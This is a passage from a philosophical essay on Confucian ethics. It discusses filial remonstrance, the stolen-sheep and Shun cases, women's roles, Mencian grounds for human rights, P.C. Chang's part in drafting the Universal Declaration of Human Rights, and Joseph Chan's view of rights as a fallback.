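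*Analects* 4.18 describes how a child should object to parents. In the version in 5000yan's *Filial Remonstrance and the Art of Gentle Persuasion*, the child should object gently and, if the parents take no notice, should "remain reverent" and "not oppose them", which means giving in. But the Chinese for "not oppose", *bu wei*, is ambiguous. The Victorian translator James Legge took it to mean that the son "does not abandon his purpose", so he tries again later.

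Mencius supports gentleness because he thought that fathers and sons who demand goodness from each other become estranged, and that nothing is worse for a family (4A18). This is sound advice about a father who drinks too much, but it is less suitable when the father is hurting someone, because the victim may not be able to wait for the son to find a tactful moment.

When someone ignores an objection, the next step depends on who made it. According to the *Book of Rites*, an early collection on ritual, a minister who has objected three times without success should leave his ruler, but a son who has done the same should follow his father, weeping. Mencius also allows ministers from the ruler's own clan to depose him if he repeatedly ignores their objections to serious faults (5B9). The person who lives with the wrongdoer therefore has the fewest options, and a modern Confucian might want her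 to have rights to fall back on.

A son could sometimes act without permission. According to the *Mencius*, the sage Shun's parents hated him and tried to kill him. *The Filiality of Shun* (2020) recounts that he married without telling them because they would have refused, leaving him without children to continue the family line, which would have been more unfilial than marrying in secret. Shun's disobedience was sensible, but Mencius justifies it by another duty to the same parents and hardly considers what Shun or his wives might have wanted.

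### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, the governor of She boasts to Confucius about a man known for being upright, who testified that his own father had stolen a sheep. Confucius replies that upright people in his village are different. Fathers there cover up for their sons and sons for their fathers, and he says uprightness lies in doing so.

The Chinese philosopher Liu Qingping used this passage as a main example in his long campaign against what he calls consanguineous affection, the Confucian habit of putting family ties first. His basic principle is to harm no one and benefit human beings. In *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?*, Liu (2009) argues that the son protects a false reputation and freedom from punishment, neither of which his father deserves. He argues that the son also fails the sheep's owner, whom he could easily have helped by telling the truth.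 Bryan Van Norden had assumed that the sheep belonged to a rich landowner. Liu sees no evidence for this and asks his readers to imagine a poor family that owned no other animal.

Defenders of Confucius answer that the penalty matters. Sarkissian's *Do filial values corrupt?* summarises their argument that a sheep thief at the time would probably have lost a hand or foot, or had the word "criminal" tattooed on his forehead. A son may reasonably refuse to help the state do this to his father over a sheep. The argument is strong, but it would not justify silence if the penalty were a fine.

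Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, defends the son's silence with an argument that doesn't depend on the penalty. He takes being upright (*zhi*, literally "straight") to include straightening what is crooked. On this interpretation, the son's task is to make his father honest. He stays silent so that he can remonstrate with his father, who is more likely to listen to a son who hasn't reported him.

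Rosemont and Ames compare the case to parents who discover that their child has been shoplifting, take her back to the shop and let her sort things out with the shopkeeper. Liu agrees that parents should do this, but he points out that these parents don't conceal anything from the victim. He is right that this goes beyond what Confucius says, since nobody in the passage mentions returning the sheep. But the parents' response is consistent with Huang's interpretation, because refusing to give evidence to the governor is different from deceiving the owner.

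The son has at least four options:

| What the son does | The owner | The father |
|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence | May recover the sheep | Probably loses a hand or foot, and trusts his son less |
| Says and does nothing | Loses the sheep | Keeps it and learns nothing |
| Persuades his father to return it | Recovers the sheep | Escapes mutilation and may improve |
| Fails to persuade him, and gives the owner one of his own sheep | Receives compensation | Keeps the stolen sheep |

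The third option is the best when it works, and the fourth is a decent substitute if the son can spare a sheep. Liu's objection has most force against the second, which *Analects* 13.18 does not rule out. If the father won't listen and the son owns nothing, the son can save either his father's hand or the owner's sheep. Silence is still defensible then, because a hand matters more than a sheep, but the owner is right to feel that he has lost his sheep to another family's loyalty.

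We also need to explain why the sheep should go back. A role ethicist might say that it should because its owner is a neighbour. But if the father had stolen it from a trader who was passing through and would never return, it would be just as important to catch up with the trader and give it back. The son's role explains why he should be the one to talk to his father, but he should tell his father to return the sheep because it belongs to the trader.

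### Shun's father kills a man

In a thought experiment in *Mencius* 7A35, a disciple asks what would happen if Shun were emperor, Gao Yao were his judge and Shun's father, Gusou, killed a man. Mencius says that Gao Yao would simply arrest him. The disciple asks whether Shun would forbid it, and Mencius says that he couldn't, because Gao Yao had proper authority to make the arrest. Shun would instead throw away the empire like a worn-out sandal, secretly carry his father to the edge of the sea and live there happily, without another thought for the empire.

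Shun's two roles conflict. As emperor he may not obstruct the judge, and as a son he can't leave his father to be executed. Mencius resolves the conflict by having him resign as emperor, since he can't resign as a son. *What Is Shun's Awful Family Doing in the Mencius?* contrasts two interpretations of this answer. Angle thinks Shun finds a way to act correctly both as a son and as emperor. Manyul Im thinks love overcomes Shun and leads him to do wrong, as could happen even to an exemplary person. Mencius's cheerful ending fits Angle's interpretation better, but it also makes the story hard to accept.

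Liu calls Shun's conduct corrupt and asks whether Confucians would still defend it if Gusou had maliciously killed one of their own parents. Van Norden had defended helping a relative escape if the relative was no longer dangerous. Liu replies with a modern case in which a Chinese official embezzles public money to send his children to a foreign university, regrets it, resigns and moves to the United States with his family, where he is a threat to nobody. Liu suspects that other officials would find this quite reasonable and that ordinary Chinese people would want him back for trial.

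The comparison is unfair to Shun in one respect. Corruption usually means abusing an office for private gain, and Shun gives up the throne because he refuses to abuse it. A corrupt emperor would have pardoned his father and kept ruling. Shun still helps a killer escape and leaves his subjects without a ruler. "Corruption" fits better in *Mencius* 5A3, where Shun gives his wicked brother Xiang the territory of Youbi. Defenders point out that Shun had officials run Youbi so that Xiang couldn't mistreat anyone. Liu answers that its people still had to pay for Xiang's comfort.

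Angle and the Chinese scholar Guo Qiyong would have found the story of Gusou more satisfying if Shun had felt some grief at the seashore. Liu objected that they were thinking about the sage's feelings and not those of the dead man's relatives. Those relatives raise the deepest difficulty for role ethics, because the dead man may also have had a son, and the *Book of Rites* says that a son should not live under the same sky as his father's killer. The role of son therefore requires Shun to hide Gusou and the dead man's son to hunt Gusou down. Both sons can fulfill the role perfectly, but it can't settle which of them should succeed.

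Gao Yao could have settled the case, because a judge treats the two families alike. His office is also a role, so a role ethicist may cite him in support of her view. But a judge is good because he ignores whose father is on trial. Peimin Ni, another of Liu's critics, suggested that Shun should have let the arrest go ahead and visited his father in prison. Liu agreed. This seems the best answer for a society with fair trials and humane prisons, since Shun remains a loyal son and the dead man's family gets a hearing.

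In *To Become a Filial Son, a Loyal Subject, or a Humane Person?* (2009), Liu argues that Confucius, Mencius and Xunzi try to harmonise these three roles, but put filial piety or loyalty first when the roles conflict. The stories about Shun support Liu's reading of Mencius. Xunzi's chapter advising sons to follow righteousness rather than their fathers is hard to reconcile with Liu's argument.

### Whether family loyalty corrupts a country

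Liu also claims that filial values have made Chinese society more corrupt. This is a causal claim, so interpreting old texts can't settle it. Sarkissian looks for evidence in studies that compare countries using surveys of culture, originally of IBM employees, and surveys of how corrupt people perceive a country to be. Two of the cultural measures resemble parts of filial piety. "Collectivism" is loyalty to close groups such as the family, and "power distance" is the acceptance of unequal power. A third measure, which Sarkissian calls assertive materialism, is the value people put on wealth and success.

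In Park's study of 37 countries, Richardson's of 47 and Getz and Volkema's of 50, power distance, but not collectivism, predicted corruption. Davis and Ruhe studied 42 countries and found that corruption was linked to both, and more strongly to materialism. Husted studied 44 and found that, among those that scored high on collectivism or power distance, materialism was the only cultural factor that made a difference. China scores high on all three measures. Taiwan and South Korea share its Confucian heritage and have similar levels of collectivism, but they score much lower on power distance and materialism.

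Sarkissian concludes that Liu's claim lacks direct support, which is fair, but the studies don't refute it either. Collectivism includes loyalty to friends and colleagues, and a few dozen national averages can't show why an official hires his nephew. The results for power distance are also less favorable to Confucians than Sarkissian's conclusion suggests, because he treats power distance as a counterpart of filial deference.

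The psychologists Yeh and Bedford distinguish reciprocal filial piety, in which children look after their parents out of gratitude, from authoritarian filial piety, in which children suppress their own wishes because their parents rank above them. If deference does more harm than affection does, a Confucian who wants less corruption should encourage the reciprocal kind and teach children to object.

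### Women's roles

Rosemont admits that the classical texts put women in subordinate roles, and those roles test all these methods of correction at once. Under the traditional rule of the "three followings", a woman followed her father before marriage, her husband during it and her son if she was widowed, and rectifying names would have made her follow them more faithfully.

Remonstrance gave a woman more freedom. *Biographies of Exemplary Women*, which the Han scholar Liu Xiang compiled in the first century BCE, includes wives and mothers who correct their husbands, sons and even kings, often with great success. But they mostly object to something a man has done. A wife could tell her husband that he was governing his district badly, and he might admire her for it, but she had no accepted way to say that she should govern it herself.

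Any modern role ethics has to change these roles, but it is hard to find a basis for changing them. Li-Hsiang Lisa Rosenlee, a philosopher who studied with Ames, makes one of the most sustained attempts in *Confucianism and Women* (2006). She denies that Confucian ethics is sexist at its core and blames much of the subordination of women on the division between *nei* and *wai*, the inner sphere of the household and the outer sphere of learning and office. Women could be skilled and virtuous in the inner sphere but had no legitimate access to the outer one, where men won public recognition. The need for sons to continue the family line and honour its ancestors made things worse, since it gave husbands a reason to take concubines. Mencius had used the same need to excuse Shun's secret marriage.

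Rosenlee keeps the relational person, *ren*, *xiao* and the idea that people in a relationship owe each other something, but drops the assignment of men and women to separate spheres. Relationships may still be unequal, as they must be between parents and small children or teachers and pupils, but the inequality must depend on what people can do for one another. In later work she proposes friendship as a model for marriage. Friendship is the only relationship between equals among Mencius's five.

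Her proposal shows that Confucians can criticise one role by borrowing the standard of another. They still need a reason to borrow from friendship rather than from the relation between ruler and minister, which many traditional moralists preferred as a model for marriage. The obvious reason is that a wife is as capable of learning, judgment and humaneness as her husband. Mencius provides a premise for it when he agrees that anyone can become a Yao or a Shun (6B2), although he probably wasn't thinking of women. This reason is Confucian, and it concerns what human beings can become, whatever their roles.

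The bride who wanted to study can tell her mother-in-law, gently and with the respect that *Analects* 4.18 requires, that a person who might become wise should have the chance to learn. If the older woman listens, the family may gain a scholar and lose very little. If she doesn't, the bride still needs permission to leave the house, even though her argument is good.

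## Grounds for rights in Confucian texts and history

The bride can give her mother-in-law a Confucian reason to let her study, but she can't insist on it. Scholars who find room for rights in Confucianism rely on a handful of passages, mostly from the *Mencius*, and on what Chinese writers and diplomats did with the idea of rights once it reached them. A passage might support rights by showing any of these things:

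- Equal worth: every human being matters, whatever his or her rank, role or conduct.
- A limit: there are things nobody may do to anyone, however much good would come of them.
- A claim: a person who is due something may demand it or let it go.

Human rights in the sense of the Universal Declaration require equal worth, limits on how a person may be treated, and the person's power to demand what is owed or excuse others from providing it. Equal worth doesn't always bring a limit with it, since a general may think all his soldiers equally valuable and still send one to die so that ten can live. A limit can also exist without the power to demand or excuse. A law against starving dogs limits what a man may do to his dog, but the dog can't demand food or excuse him from providing it.

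### A child, a beggar and an innocent man

In *Mencius* 2A6, Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. They would not feel this to please the child's parents or to win a good name among neighbours and friends. He concludes that everyone has the beginnings of four virtues, including humaneness, just as everyone has four limbs.

The passage poses a problem for the source claim, because the man has no role in the child's life and Mencius sets aside his relations with everyone who does. If worth depends on being able to become good, the passage also supports equal worth, since the child has the same beginnings as the man. But the man's pity doesn't show that the child has a right to rescue. In 1A7, King Xuan of Qi pities a trembling ox on its way to sacrifice and has a sheep killed instead. Mencius thinks well of the king for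 his pity, but he doesn't suggest that the ox had a claim on him.

*Mencius* 6A17 is better evidence of equal worth. Mencius says that everyone wants to be noble (*gui*, 貴) and has something noble within himself that he fails to think about. The nobility people usually prize is insecure, because the powerful Zhao Meng can degrade anyone he can honour. The sinologist Roetz, in *Human Rights in China*, translates *gui* here as "dignity", but another scholar, Hans-Georg Möller, thinks this brings in the wrong associations. Under either translation, Mencius is describing something that no ruler can give or take away.

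It is less clear whether a wicked person still has this worth. Mencius says that people can sink until they resemble animals, and Roetz quotes Ames's 1988 remark that those who violate social relations are "truly brutes". Roetz replies with another passage from the *Mencius*. Ox Mountain was once covered with trees, but axes and cattle stripped it, and people who see it bare suppose that nothing ever grew there. In the same way, people who see a man behave like a beast wrongly suppose that he never had the capacity for goodness. On this reading, worth depends on what someone could become, so a murderer keeps it. Someone with brain damage so severe that she could never tell right from wrong might not have it, but Mencius doesn't discuss such a case.

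Irene Bloom, an American scholar who translated the *Mencius*, argued in *Fundamental Intuitions and Consensus Statements* (1998) that such passages express a belief in human equality and dignity that gives modern human rights documents moral support. In steps, a case like hers runs:

1. Every human being has the beginnings of goodness.
2. These beginnings give everyone a nobility that no ruler can confer or remove.
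3. So all human beings have equal dignity, whatever their rank.
4. Anyone with dignity ought to receive treatment that respects it.
5. So there are things that nobody may do to a human being.

The passages above support the first three steps. For the fourth, Roetz cites Mencius telling King Hui of Liang that keeping fat meat in his kitchen and fat horses in his stables while his people starve is like letting beasts devour men (1A4). In 6A10, a beggar who needs food to stay alive refuses it when the giver offers it with a kick. He acts on his own worth against someone more powerful, which is unusual in these passages, but he can only refuse the food and can't demand that it be given without the kick.

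The best evidence for the last step is *Mencius* 2A2, where a disciple asks what Confucius had in common with two earlier sages, Bo Yi and Yi Yin. Mencius says that any of them could have united the empire from a small territory, but that none would have done a single wrong or killed a single innocent person to gain it. A sage's rule would have benefited millions, so this is a real limit. Xunzi says nearly the same. But both describe what good men refuse to do, and neither mentions what the innocent person could claim on his own behalf. We don't know whether Mencius would have let him waive the protection by offering to die so that a sage could rule.

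In *The Idea of Human Dignity in Classical Chinese Philosophy*, the legal scholar Zhang tries to derive rights from human dignity. He concedes that the classical texts don't explicitly mention dignity, but thinks the concept fits them better than any other. He argues that respecting dignity is a universal duty, and that a universal duty on the state and society confers rights on the individual. This last step does not follow, because the law could impose a dog owner's duty on everyone without giving the dog a claim. The texts support Bloom's more modest conclusion.

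### Who may overthrow a tyrant

Mencius's remark that the rebels who killed the last Shang king had killed a mere fellow (1B8) looks more like a claim that people can assert. Many scholars, including Tu Wei-ming and Seung-hwan Lee, have credited Mencius with a popular right of rebellion. In *The Right of Self-Defense in Confucianism*, Lo also finds a right of self-defence in the *Mencius* and points out that Mencius approved of revolution and killing tyrants.

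Tiwald (2008), in *A Right of Rebellion in the Mengzi?*, objects that 1B8 shows only that someone may depose a tyrant. His argument is:

1. The people have a right of rebellion only if their own judgment about when to rebel, and under whom, helps to make a rebellion legitimate.
2. Mencius allows only "Heaven's Delegated Official" to overthrow a ruler.
3. Only someone who already governs a territory can qualify as this official.
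4. The people's affection shows whom Heaven has chosen, but Mencius doesn't treat it as a political judgment.
5. So Mencius gives the people no right of rebellion.

The second premise comes from 2B8. An adviser in Qi asked Mencius whether it was all right to attack the state of Yan, and Mencius said yes. After Qi attacked, Mencius explained that he would have answered differently if the man had asked who was allowed to attack. Similarly, he said, a murderer may deserve death, but only the marshal may execute him.

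Tiwald supports the third premise with 2A5, where the sign of Heaven's approval is that people in neighbouring states look up to a ruler as a parent. A commoner has no state in which to earn such love. Mencius explains that even Confucius never ruled the empire, because no emperor recommended him (5A6).

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. Mencius looks at whose fields farmers want to till, whose roads travellers use and whom people praise in songs. Tiwald compares this with a mother who learns something about a teacher from her children's complaints but decides for herself what to do. An opponent could cite 1B7, where Mencius advises a king to promote a man only when all the people call him worthy. But Mencius adds that the king should then look into it himself, so the people only advise him.

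In *Shuwu's Tragedy*, Tao (2026) finds support for Tiwald in a case from 632 BCE. Shuwu, a prince of Wey, governed while his elder brother, the duke, was in exile. The duke murdered him just as Shuwu was planning to hand back the throne. The minister Yuan Xuan fled and accused the duke before the most powerful lord of the day, which led to more killing in Wey. Later Confucians argued about whether even a minister was entitled to accuse his ruler. If a senior minister's entitlement to do so was in doubt, a farmer's revolt would have been even harder to defend.

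I think Tiwald is right about the text. Mencius does excuse passive resistance. When the people of Zou let their officers die in battle, he tells their duke not to blame them, because the officers had let them starve (1B12). But this is more like a liberty than a claim, since the people may hold back but can't require anything of the duke. Mencius never lets the people press a claim themselves. This weakens the objection that they have a claim which a righteous prince presses for them, as a guardian sues on behalf of a child, because a child can sue without a guardian after growing up.

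Tiwald sees an advantage in this arrangement, because a government can often fool people about its courage and principles but seldom about whether they are safe and well fed. That is a good reason to count their contentment as evidence, but not to ignore their opinions. In the fourteenth century, the first Ming emperor had passages critical of rulers cut from the *Mencius*, evidently fearing that readers would take more from them than Mencius had intended.

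### The gatekeeper's share

Early Chinese writers had a word for what is due to a particular person. *Fen* (分) means a share or allotment, and it covers both what someone in a role must do and what he should receive. Xunzi says that people want more than there is and would fight if the ancient kings had not used ritual to settle their shares. With shares settled, he says, one man may have the whole empire as his income without thinking it too much, and a gatekeeper may live on his wage without thinking it too little.

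Shen Dao, who was not a Confucian, explained the effect with hares. A hundred people will chase a loose hare because nobody's share in it is settled. When hares are piled up at the market, passers-by leave them alone, though they still want one. The trader can sell a hare or give it away, which makes her share a claim-right like the one the farmer had to his ox.

Mencius also understood claims of this kind. In 2B4 he asks a local governor whether a man who has agreed to look after someone else's cattle and sheep, but can't find pasture, should return them to their owner or stand and watch them die. The governor sees that he is at fault, because people in his district have starved. The owner plainly has a claim against the herdsman, but in this comparison the owner represents the king and the animals represent the people, so the claim belongs to the king rather than the people.

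Ministers fared better than farmers. *To Obey or Not to Obey?* (2016) argues that Mencius based a minister's ethics on something like a contract, which let him resign if he couldn't do his duty or if his ruler would not take his advice.

Role ethicists can welcome *fen*, because it gives people claims without requiring them to be autonomous individuals. But a theory of human rights would have to add a lot to it. The gatekeeper has a claim to his wages, but he loses it when he is dismissed. He keeps his inner nobility, but it doesn't entitle him to demand anything. To derive a human right from these ideas, a Confucian would have to treat being human as a position that has its own share and from which nobody can be dismissed. No classical Confucian seems to have done so.

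### P.C. Chang and Article 1

Rosemont described the Universal Declaration as a product of the Western democracies, but the vice-chairman of its drafting committee was Peng Chun Chang, a Chinese philosopher and diplomat. Eleanor Roosevelt of the United States chaired the committee, and the other members came from Australia, Chile, France, Lebanon, the Soviet Union and Britain.

On 17 June 1947, the committee discussed a draft of Article 1 that based human equality on reason. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 8th meeting* (1947), Chang wanted to add an idea that translates literally from Chinese as "two-man-mindedness". He suggested "sympathy" or "consciousness of his fellow men" as English equivalents. Roosevelt agreed and proposed saying that people must also have a sense of understanding of those around them. Later in the meeting, Chang suggested replacing "life" with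 "dignity" in another article, so that it would require respect for human dignity.

The record doesn't include Chang's Chinese word, but he was almost certainly describing *ren* (仁), whose character combines "person" and "two". The final Article 1 refers to "reason and conscience". The University of Oxford's *Chinese have no concept of human rights* recounts that *ren* was translated as "conscience", which departed from what Chang meant. Being humane requires another person, whereas someone can consult their conscience alone. The article's closing phrase, "a spirit of brotherhood", is closer to *ren*, but Chang was not its source, because René Cassin of France had already put the idea that men are brothers into the draft.

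Chang also helped keep references to God out of the article. In October 1948, Brazil proposed saying that human beings were created in God's image, and Belgium's delegate warned that even the words "by nature" would start long philosophical arguments (United Nations, 1948). According to National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights*, Chang supported deleting "by nature" so that believers and unbelievers could both accept the text. Roth (2023), in *P.C. Chang, Multicultural Confucian Philosopher and Human Rights Champion*, credits him with influencing the Declaration's religious neutrality and its broad range of rights. Religion Unplugged's *Confucianism And The Universal Declaration Of Human Rights* (2023) also credits him with a major part in Article 27, on culture and science.

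Rosemont was still partly right. Much of Asia and Africa was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. Roetz notes that in 1947 the American Anthropological Association had warned against declaring one culture's values universal. Chang had taken his doctorate in New York and drew on Western philosophy as well as Confucian ethics. His part in the drafting shows that someone could use *ren* to describe the people who hold rights, though it doesn't prove that the *Analects* contains rights. Rosemont complained that theories of rights reduce a human being to a reasoning mind. Chang made nearly the same complaint about the draft, but he tried to correct its picture of human beings while keeping the rights.

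### From *quanli* to a false choice

The usual Chinese word for rights, *quanli* (權利), acquired this meaning in 1864, when the American missionary W. A. P. Martin used it in translating a textbook of international law. The choice was unlucky because the two characters mean "power" and "benefit", and Xunzi had used them together for the kind of temptation that cannot sway a cultivated person.

In *Human Rights and Chinese Thought* (2002), Stephen Angle argues that Chinese writers took up the Western idea of rights for their own reasons, rather than simply copying it or copying it badly. Some of those reasons went back to older Confucian arguments about which human desires are legitimate. The result was a Chinese debate about rights, whose participants disagreed as much as Europeans did.

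In 1902 Liang Qichao, a reformer with a classical education, wrote that the Chinese were good at talking about *ren* and Westerners at talking about righteousness. He argued that a person who practises *ren* towards others doesn't take away their freedom, but a person who waits for others to practise it towards him has given up his own. His criticism applies when Mencius rebukes a king on behalf of starving people, because the people make no claim for themselves. But Liang also valued rights because citizens who defended theirs would make a stronger nation, and a government can use that reason to deny citizens any rights that seem to weaken the nation.

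Angle's history makes it hard to argue that rights are simply foreign to China, but it doesn't show that they have been secure there. Roetz blames this insecurity on war, colonialism and an unsupportive intellectual climate more than on culture, and notes that Britain made little effort to democratise Hong Kong until its last years there. The People's Republic wrote human rights into its constitution in 2004, but under Article 51 citizens' freedoms may not infringe the interests of the state, society or the collective. In a 1991 white paper, the government had named subsistence the most fundamental right, which in practice depends on state-directed development. Mencius would have approved of feeding the people, but this policy, much like his own view, expects the government to provide for them while giving them little power to make it do so.

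Buljan (2025) argues in *Human Rights and Confucian Values* that the choice between the two is a false dichotomy. She quotes Liu Huaqiu, who led China's delegation to a 1993 United Nations conference in Vienna, as saying that countries with different histories understand human rights differently. Buljan shares his dislike of imposing Western standards, but she denies that an idea's origin determines how widely it is valid, and she thinks that violating basic rights in the name of tradition is unacceptable.

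She concedes that the fit is imperfect. She describes an assistant who published a harsh review of his own professor's book on Kant, believing he had a right to, after which the two stopped speaking. A Confucian, she says, would have pointed out the mistakes respectfully and in private, and would not have insisted if the professor refused to listen. As points of agreement, she matches the Declaration's "spirit of brotherhood" with *Analects* 12.5, where a disciple tells a lonely man that the whole world can be his brothers, and cites *shu*, the rule against doing to others what you would not want yourself.

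Buljan concludes that the Confucian texts support rights if these come from our relationships and our membership of a community whose members are responsible for one another, but not if they rest only on individual autonomy. This refutes the claim that a Confucian must reject rights. But Confucianism and rights can be compatible in general and still conflict in a particular case, as they do for the assistant, who has to decide whether to publish. Basing rights on membership also brings back the gatekeeper's problem, because a community can expel people, who may then need rights more than ever.

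### Whether these readings import the individual

Ames and Rosemont would probably answer that Bloom, Roetz and Zhang have read the individual into Mencius. "Dignity" and "rights" belong to the cluster of English words that Rosemont warned against. Ames could add, as in his acorn example, that full humanity is an achievement, and that it is therefore a mistake to find a complete bearer of rights in four beginnings that have hardly started to grow.

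This answer succeeds against anyone who reads the *Mencius* as giving people claims they can press against their rulers. Roetz himself says the people have a "moral quasi-right", and that to get any further we must think with Mencius against Mencius. Mencius was a monarchist and an elitist, and intolerant of other opinions.

The answer is much weaker against the idea of equal worth. Mencius says that the beginnings of virtue are in us originally, not added from outside (6A6). He also thinks that people are owed decent treatment before they have achieved anything. In 1A7, he says that people without a steady livelihood will not have steady hearts and will turn to crime, and that a ruler who then punishes them has set a trap for them. He wants the king to make sure they have enough to live on before leading them towards goodness. If people's worth depended on cultivated relationships, the starving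 would have the weakest claim to food, because they have had the least chance to cultivate any.

Finding worth in these passages doesn't require an autonomous individual either. The beggar who refuses the food is a hungry man whom somebody has kicked, not a reasoner detached from every relationship, and Mencius expects his readers to understand why he would rather die than eat. A Confucian who also gave him a claim would be adding to Mencius, but Mencius's own experience suggests a reason to do so. In 1B6, he asks King Xuan of Qi what he would do about a marshal who couldn't manage his soldiers, and the king says he would get rid of him. Mencius then asks what should happen when someone can't govern the country. The king turns to his attendants and changes the subject, and nobody there can make him answer.

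## Rights as a fallback when relationships fail

Most modern Confucian philosophers want ordinary people to have more protection from their rulers and relatives than Mencius gave them. They disagree about whether rights should provide it and whether people should use those rights every day or only after everything else has failed.

### Duties without rights

Ames gave rights very little weight. In "Rites as Rights" (1988), he proposed that *li*, the shared forms of ritual and courtesy, could serve most of the purposes that Westerners expect rights to serve. Custom and social pressure already keep most of social life in order without the courts. People queue for a bus, for example, and anyone who pushes in gets angry looks. Ames also feared that people who rely on the law become worse at accommodating one another. But he did not exclude rights completely. Tiwald, in *作为“备用机制”的儒家权利* ("Confucian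 Rights as a 'Fallback Apparatus'"), notes that Ames called them a last resort.

*Li* protects people only as well as those around them understand it. Angry looks work on a queue-jumper because the other passengers disapprove of him, but they would do nothing for a bride who needs her mother-in-law's permission to leave the house if her husband's family and all the neighbours think that is proper.

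Shun and Wong's *Confucian Ethics* (2004), a collection of essays, opens with the philosopher Craig Ihara's argument that people can have duties and do wrong without anyone having individual rights. In his example, a basketball team's point guard, who runs the attack, fails to pass to the centre, who is standing unguarded under the basket. She has made a mistake, her teammates may complain, and if she keeps doing it she will probably lose her place. But nobody would say she had violated the centre's right to the ball. That would mean the ball was the centre's due, and the centre had more reason than the rest of the team to be angry. Ihara thinks a dance company works the same way.

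This seems right about a missed pass. But if a dancer carelessly drops his partner and breaks her ankle, she has a complaint that the rest of the company doesn't have, even though they all lose the performance. Ihara can accept part of this. In Shun and Wong's summary, he thinks people have legitimate claims on one another, but that a community's norms create them. Even Rosemont, in the same collection, allows for rights based on a relational view of the self. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how much the word "rights" should imply.

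Ihara agrees that outsiders must sometimes step in to protect children from their families. According to Tiwald, however, Ihara thinks that rights, including a child's right to protection, appear only when the family is in crisis. This view makes it hard to explain how anyone could act in time, because a social worker must already have the legal power to intervene, and a child who calls for help must already know that such help exists.

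Ihara also mentions that basketball players do talk about rights when they negotiate contracts. Professionals can do this because they joined the team by agreement and can leave it. A daughter did not join her family by agreement and cannot leave it in the same way, so she may need a right more than a player does.

### The mother who read the letters

Joseph Chan believes that people should have rights all the time but should rarely need to mention them. In HKU Bulletin's *Breaking the Impasse* (2013), he gives the example of a mother who reads her daughter's letters to find out about her life. A Western daughter might object at once that her mother had no right to do so, while a Confucian daughter would start by telling her mother that she could have asked, which Chan calls a gentle reminder. He reserves appeals to rights for a serious breakdown, such as a husband's abuse of his wife.

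His argument for fallback rights can be put like this:

1. In a good relationship, care, respect and shared ritual protect each person's basic interests.
2. People who assert rights against each other when care would be enough damage the relationship.
3. Real people are not always virtuous, so relationships sometimes break down.
4. When a relationship breaks down, the weaker person can't protect herself by appealing to the stronger one's care.
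5. A right that the law enforces can protect her without the stronger person's goodwill.
6. So people should have enforceable rights, but should normally try other means before using them.

Tiwald illustrates the second premise with a man who helps pay for his younger brother's education. If he does it because his brother has a right to the money, he has begun to think about their interests separately, and about what someone could force him to do. He gives the same help he would have given out of love, but his relationship with his brother is less brotherly.

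The letters are an easy case because the daughter can safely talk to her mother. If they had come from a boyfriend her mother had forbidden her to see, her mother would not have got an honest answer by asking. Even the gentle reminder, "You could have asked me," depends on a right, because it makes sense only if the daughter was entitled to decide what to tell. *Privacy, Human Rights and Confucianism* points out that philosophers still debate whether privacy is a moral human right, but the mother can understand the reminder without settling that question, as long as she accepts that the letters belong to her daughter.

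Many liberals share Chan's reluctance to bring rights into family life. John Rawls thought that families would lose something if their members kept appealing to principles of political justice. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that married couples need legal rights so that both know what they can rely on if affection fades. Tiwald concludes that treating rights as a fallback is not enough to distinguish Confucians from liberals.

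### Nowheresville

In "The Nature and Value of Rights" (1970), the American philosopher Joel Feinberg described an imaginary place called Nowheresville. Its residents are as kind and sympathetic as people can be, and they have duties to treat one another well, but none of them has any rights.

Suppose a landlord in Nowheresville keeps a tenant's deposit. The tenant may tell him that he has acted badly and ask him to be kinder, but she can't demand the money as hers. Feinberg thought that making a claim gives the other person a new reason to act, as well as stating a fact. He also connected claims with self-respect. Someone who can make them faces other people as an equal and doesn't have to depend on their good nature.

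Chan sees nothing wrong with a society like Nowheresville in itself. According to Li (2017) in *Education as a Human Right*, Chan's concern is that people probably can't achieve such a society, or at least can't keep it going for long. Chan and Feinberg therefore disagree only about a perfect society. If no landlord in Nowheresville had wrongly kept a tenant's deposit in a hundred years, Chan would say the tenants lacked nothing important, while Feinberg would say they still lacked the standing to make a claim.

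Feinberg's appeal to self-respect is not decisive, because a person can have self-respect without the power to demand anything. Mencius's beggar has no such power, yet he would rather starve than take food from a man who has kicked him.

Without rights, people in Nowheresville also lose a way of being generous, and Confucians should find this loss harder to dismiss. Tiwald discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Meyer, in which a man called Bert reaches the last free machine in a launderette but lets a neighbour with tomato juice on his shirt go first. Bert is generous partly because he had a right to the machine and gave it up. Tiwald answers on the Confucians' behalf that generosity may need only the freedom to decide, which a ruler has when he chooses to help his people. This is a fair reply about rulers, but it doesn't cover debts. A farmer can't forgive his neighbour the loan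 of an ox unless the neighbour owes it to him, so people in Nowheresville, who have no claims on each other, could give presents but not forgive debts.

Tiwald describes Confucian fallback rights as "remedy-dependent", meaning that they have value only because they can repair failures. If so, a government could announce that society was now harmonious and that nobody needed them any more. Chan has a good answer, which is that relationships never stay good everywhere, so there is always a reason to have rights. But he has to win this argument about the state of society to defend rights, whereas Feinberg does not.

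### Rights that nobody uses

In the interview, Chan said that Confucians would turn to rights "only when relationships break down completely". Taken literally, this would make the fallback useless. For a right to protect a wife when her husband attacks her, the law must already exist, she must know about it, and the police must respond when she calls. Her husband will know about the law too. The right is therefore present throughout the marriage, even if neither of them ever mentions it.

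Waldron thinks that such a background right can help a relationship. His grocer lets regular customers buy on credit and orders small things specially for them. He can be friendly because he knows that he could get his money back in the end. Tiwald doubts that the early Confucians would have approved, since they would not want the grocer to think about his legal position at all. He cites Mencius's story of how the old markets declined. People used to exchange what they had for what they needed, but then a greedy man climbed a mound to look for every possible profit, and officials began to tax the traders.

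But one can regret that people need laws and still want to keep them. In the *Kongzi jiayu*, a later collection of stories about Confucius, he establishes laws as minister of justice in Lu and never has to use them, because nobody is wicked. Li doubts that this happened but thinks the ideal is clear. Even in the story, Confucius does not abolish the laws.

Some evidence also comes from marriage. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (2006), the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that domestic violence fell by roughly 30 per cent in American states that began to let either spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Some of the fall probably came from victims who left. But violence may also have fallen in marriages that lasted, because each spouse now knew that the other could leave.

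Chan can accept all of this if "fallback" describes when people should invoke their rights, not when they have them. The daughter already has a claim to privacy when she gives her mother the gentle reminder, but she chooses not to press it.

### Who decides that a marriage has failed

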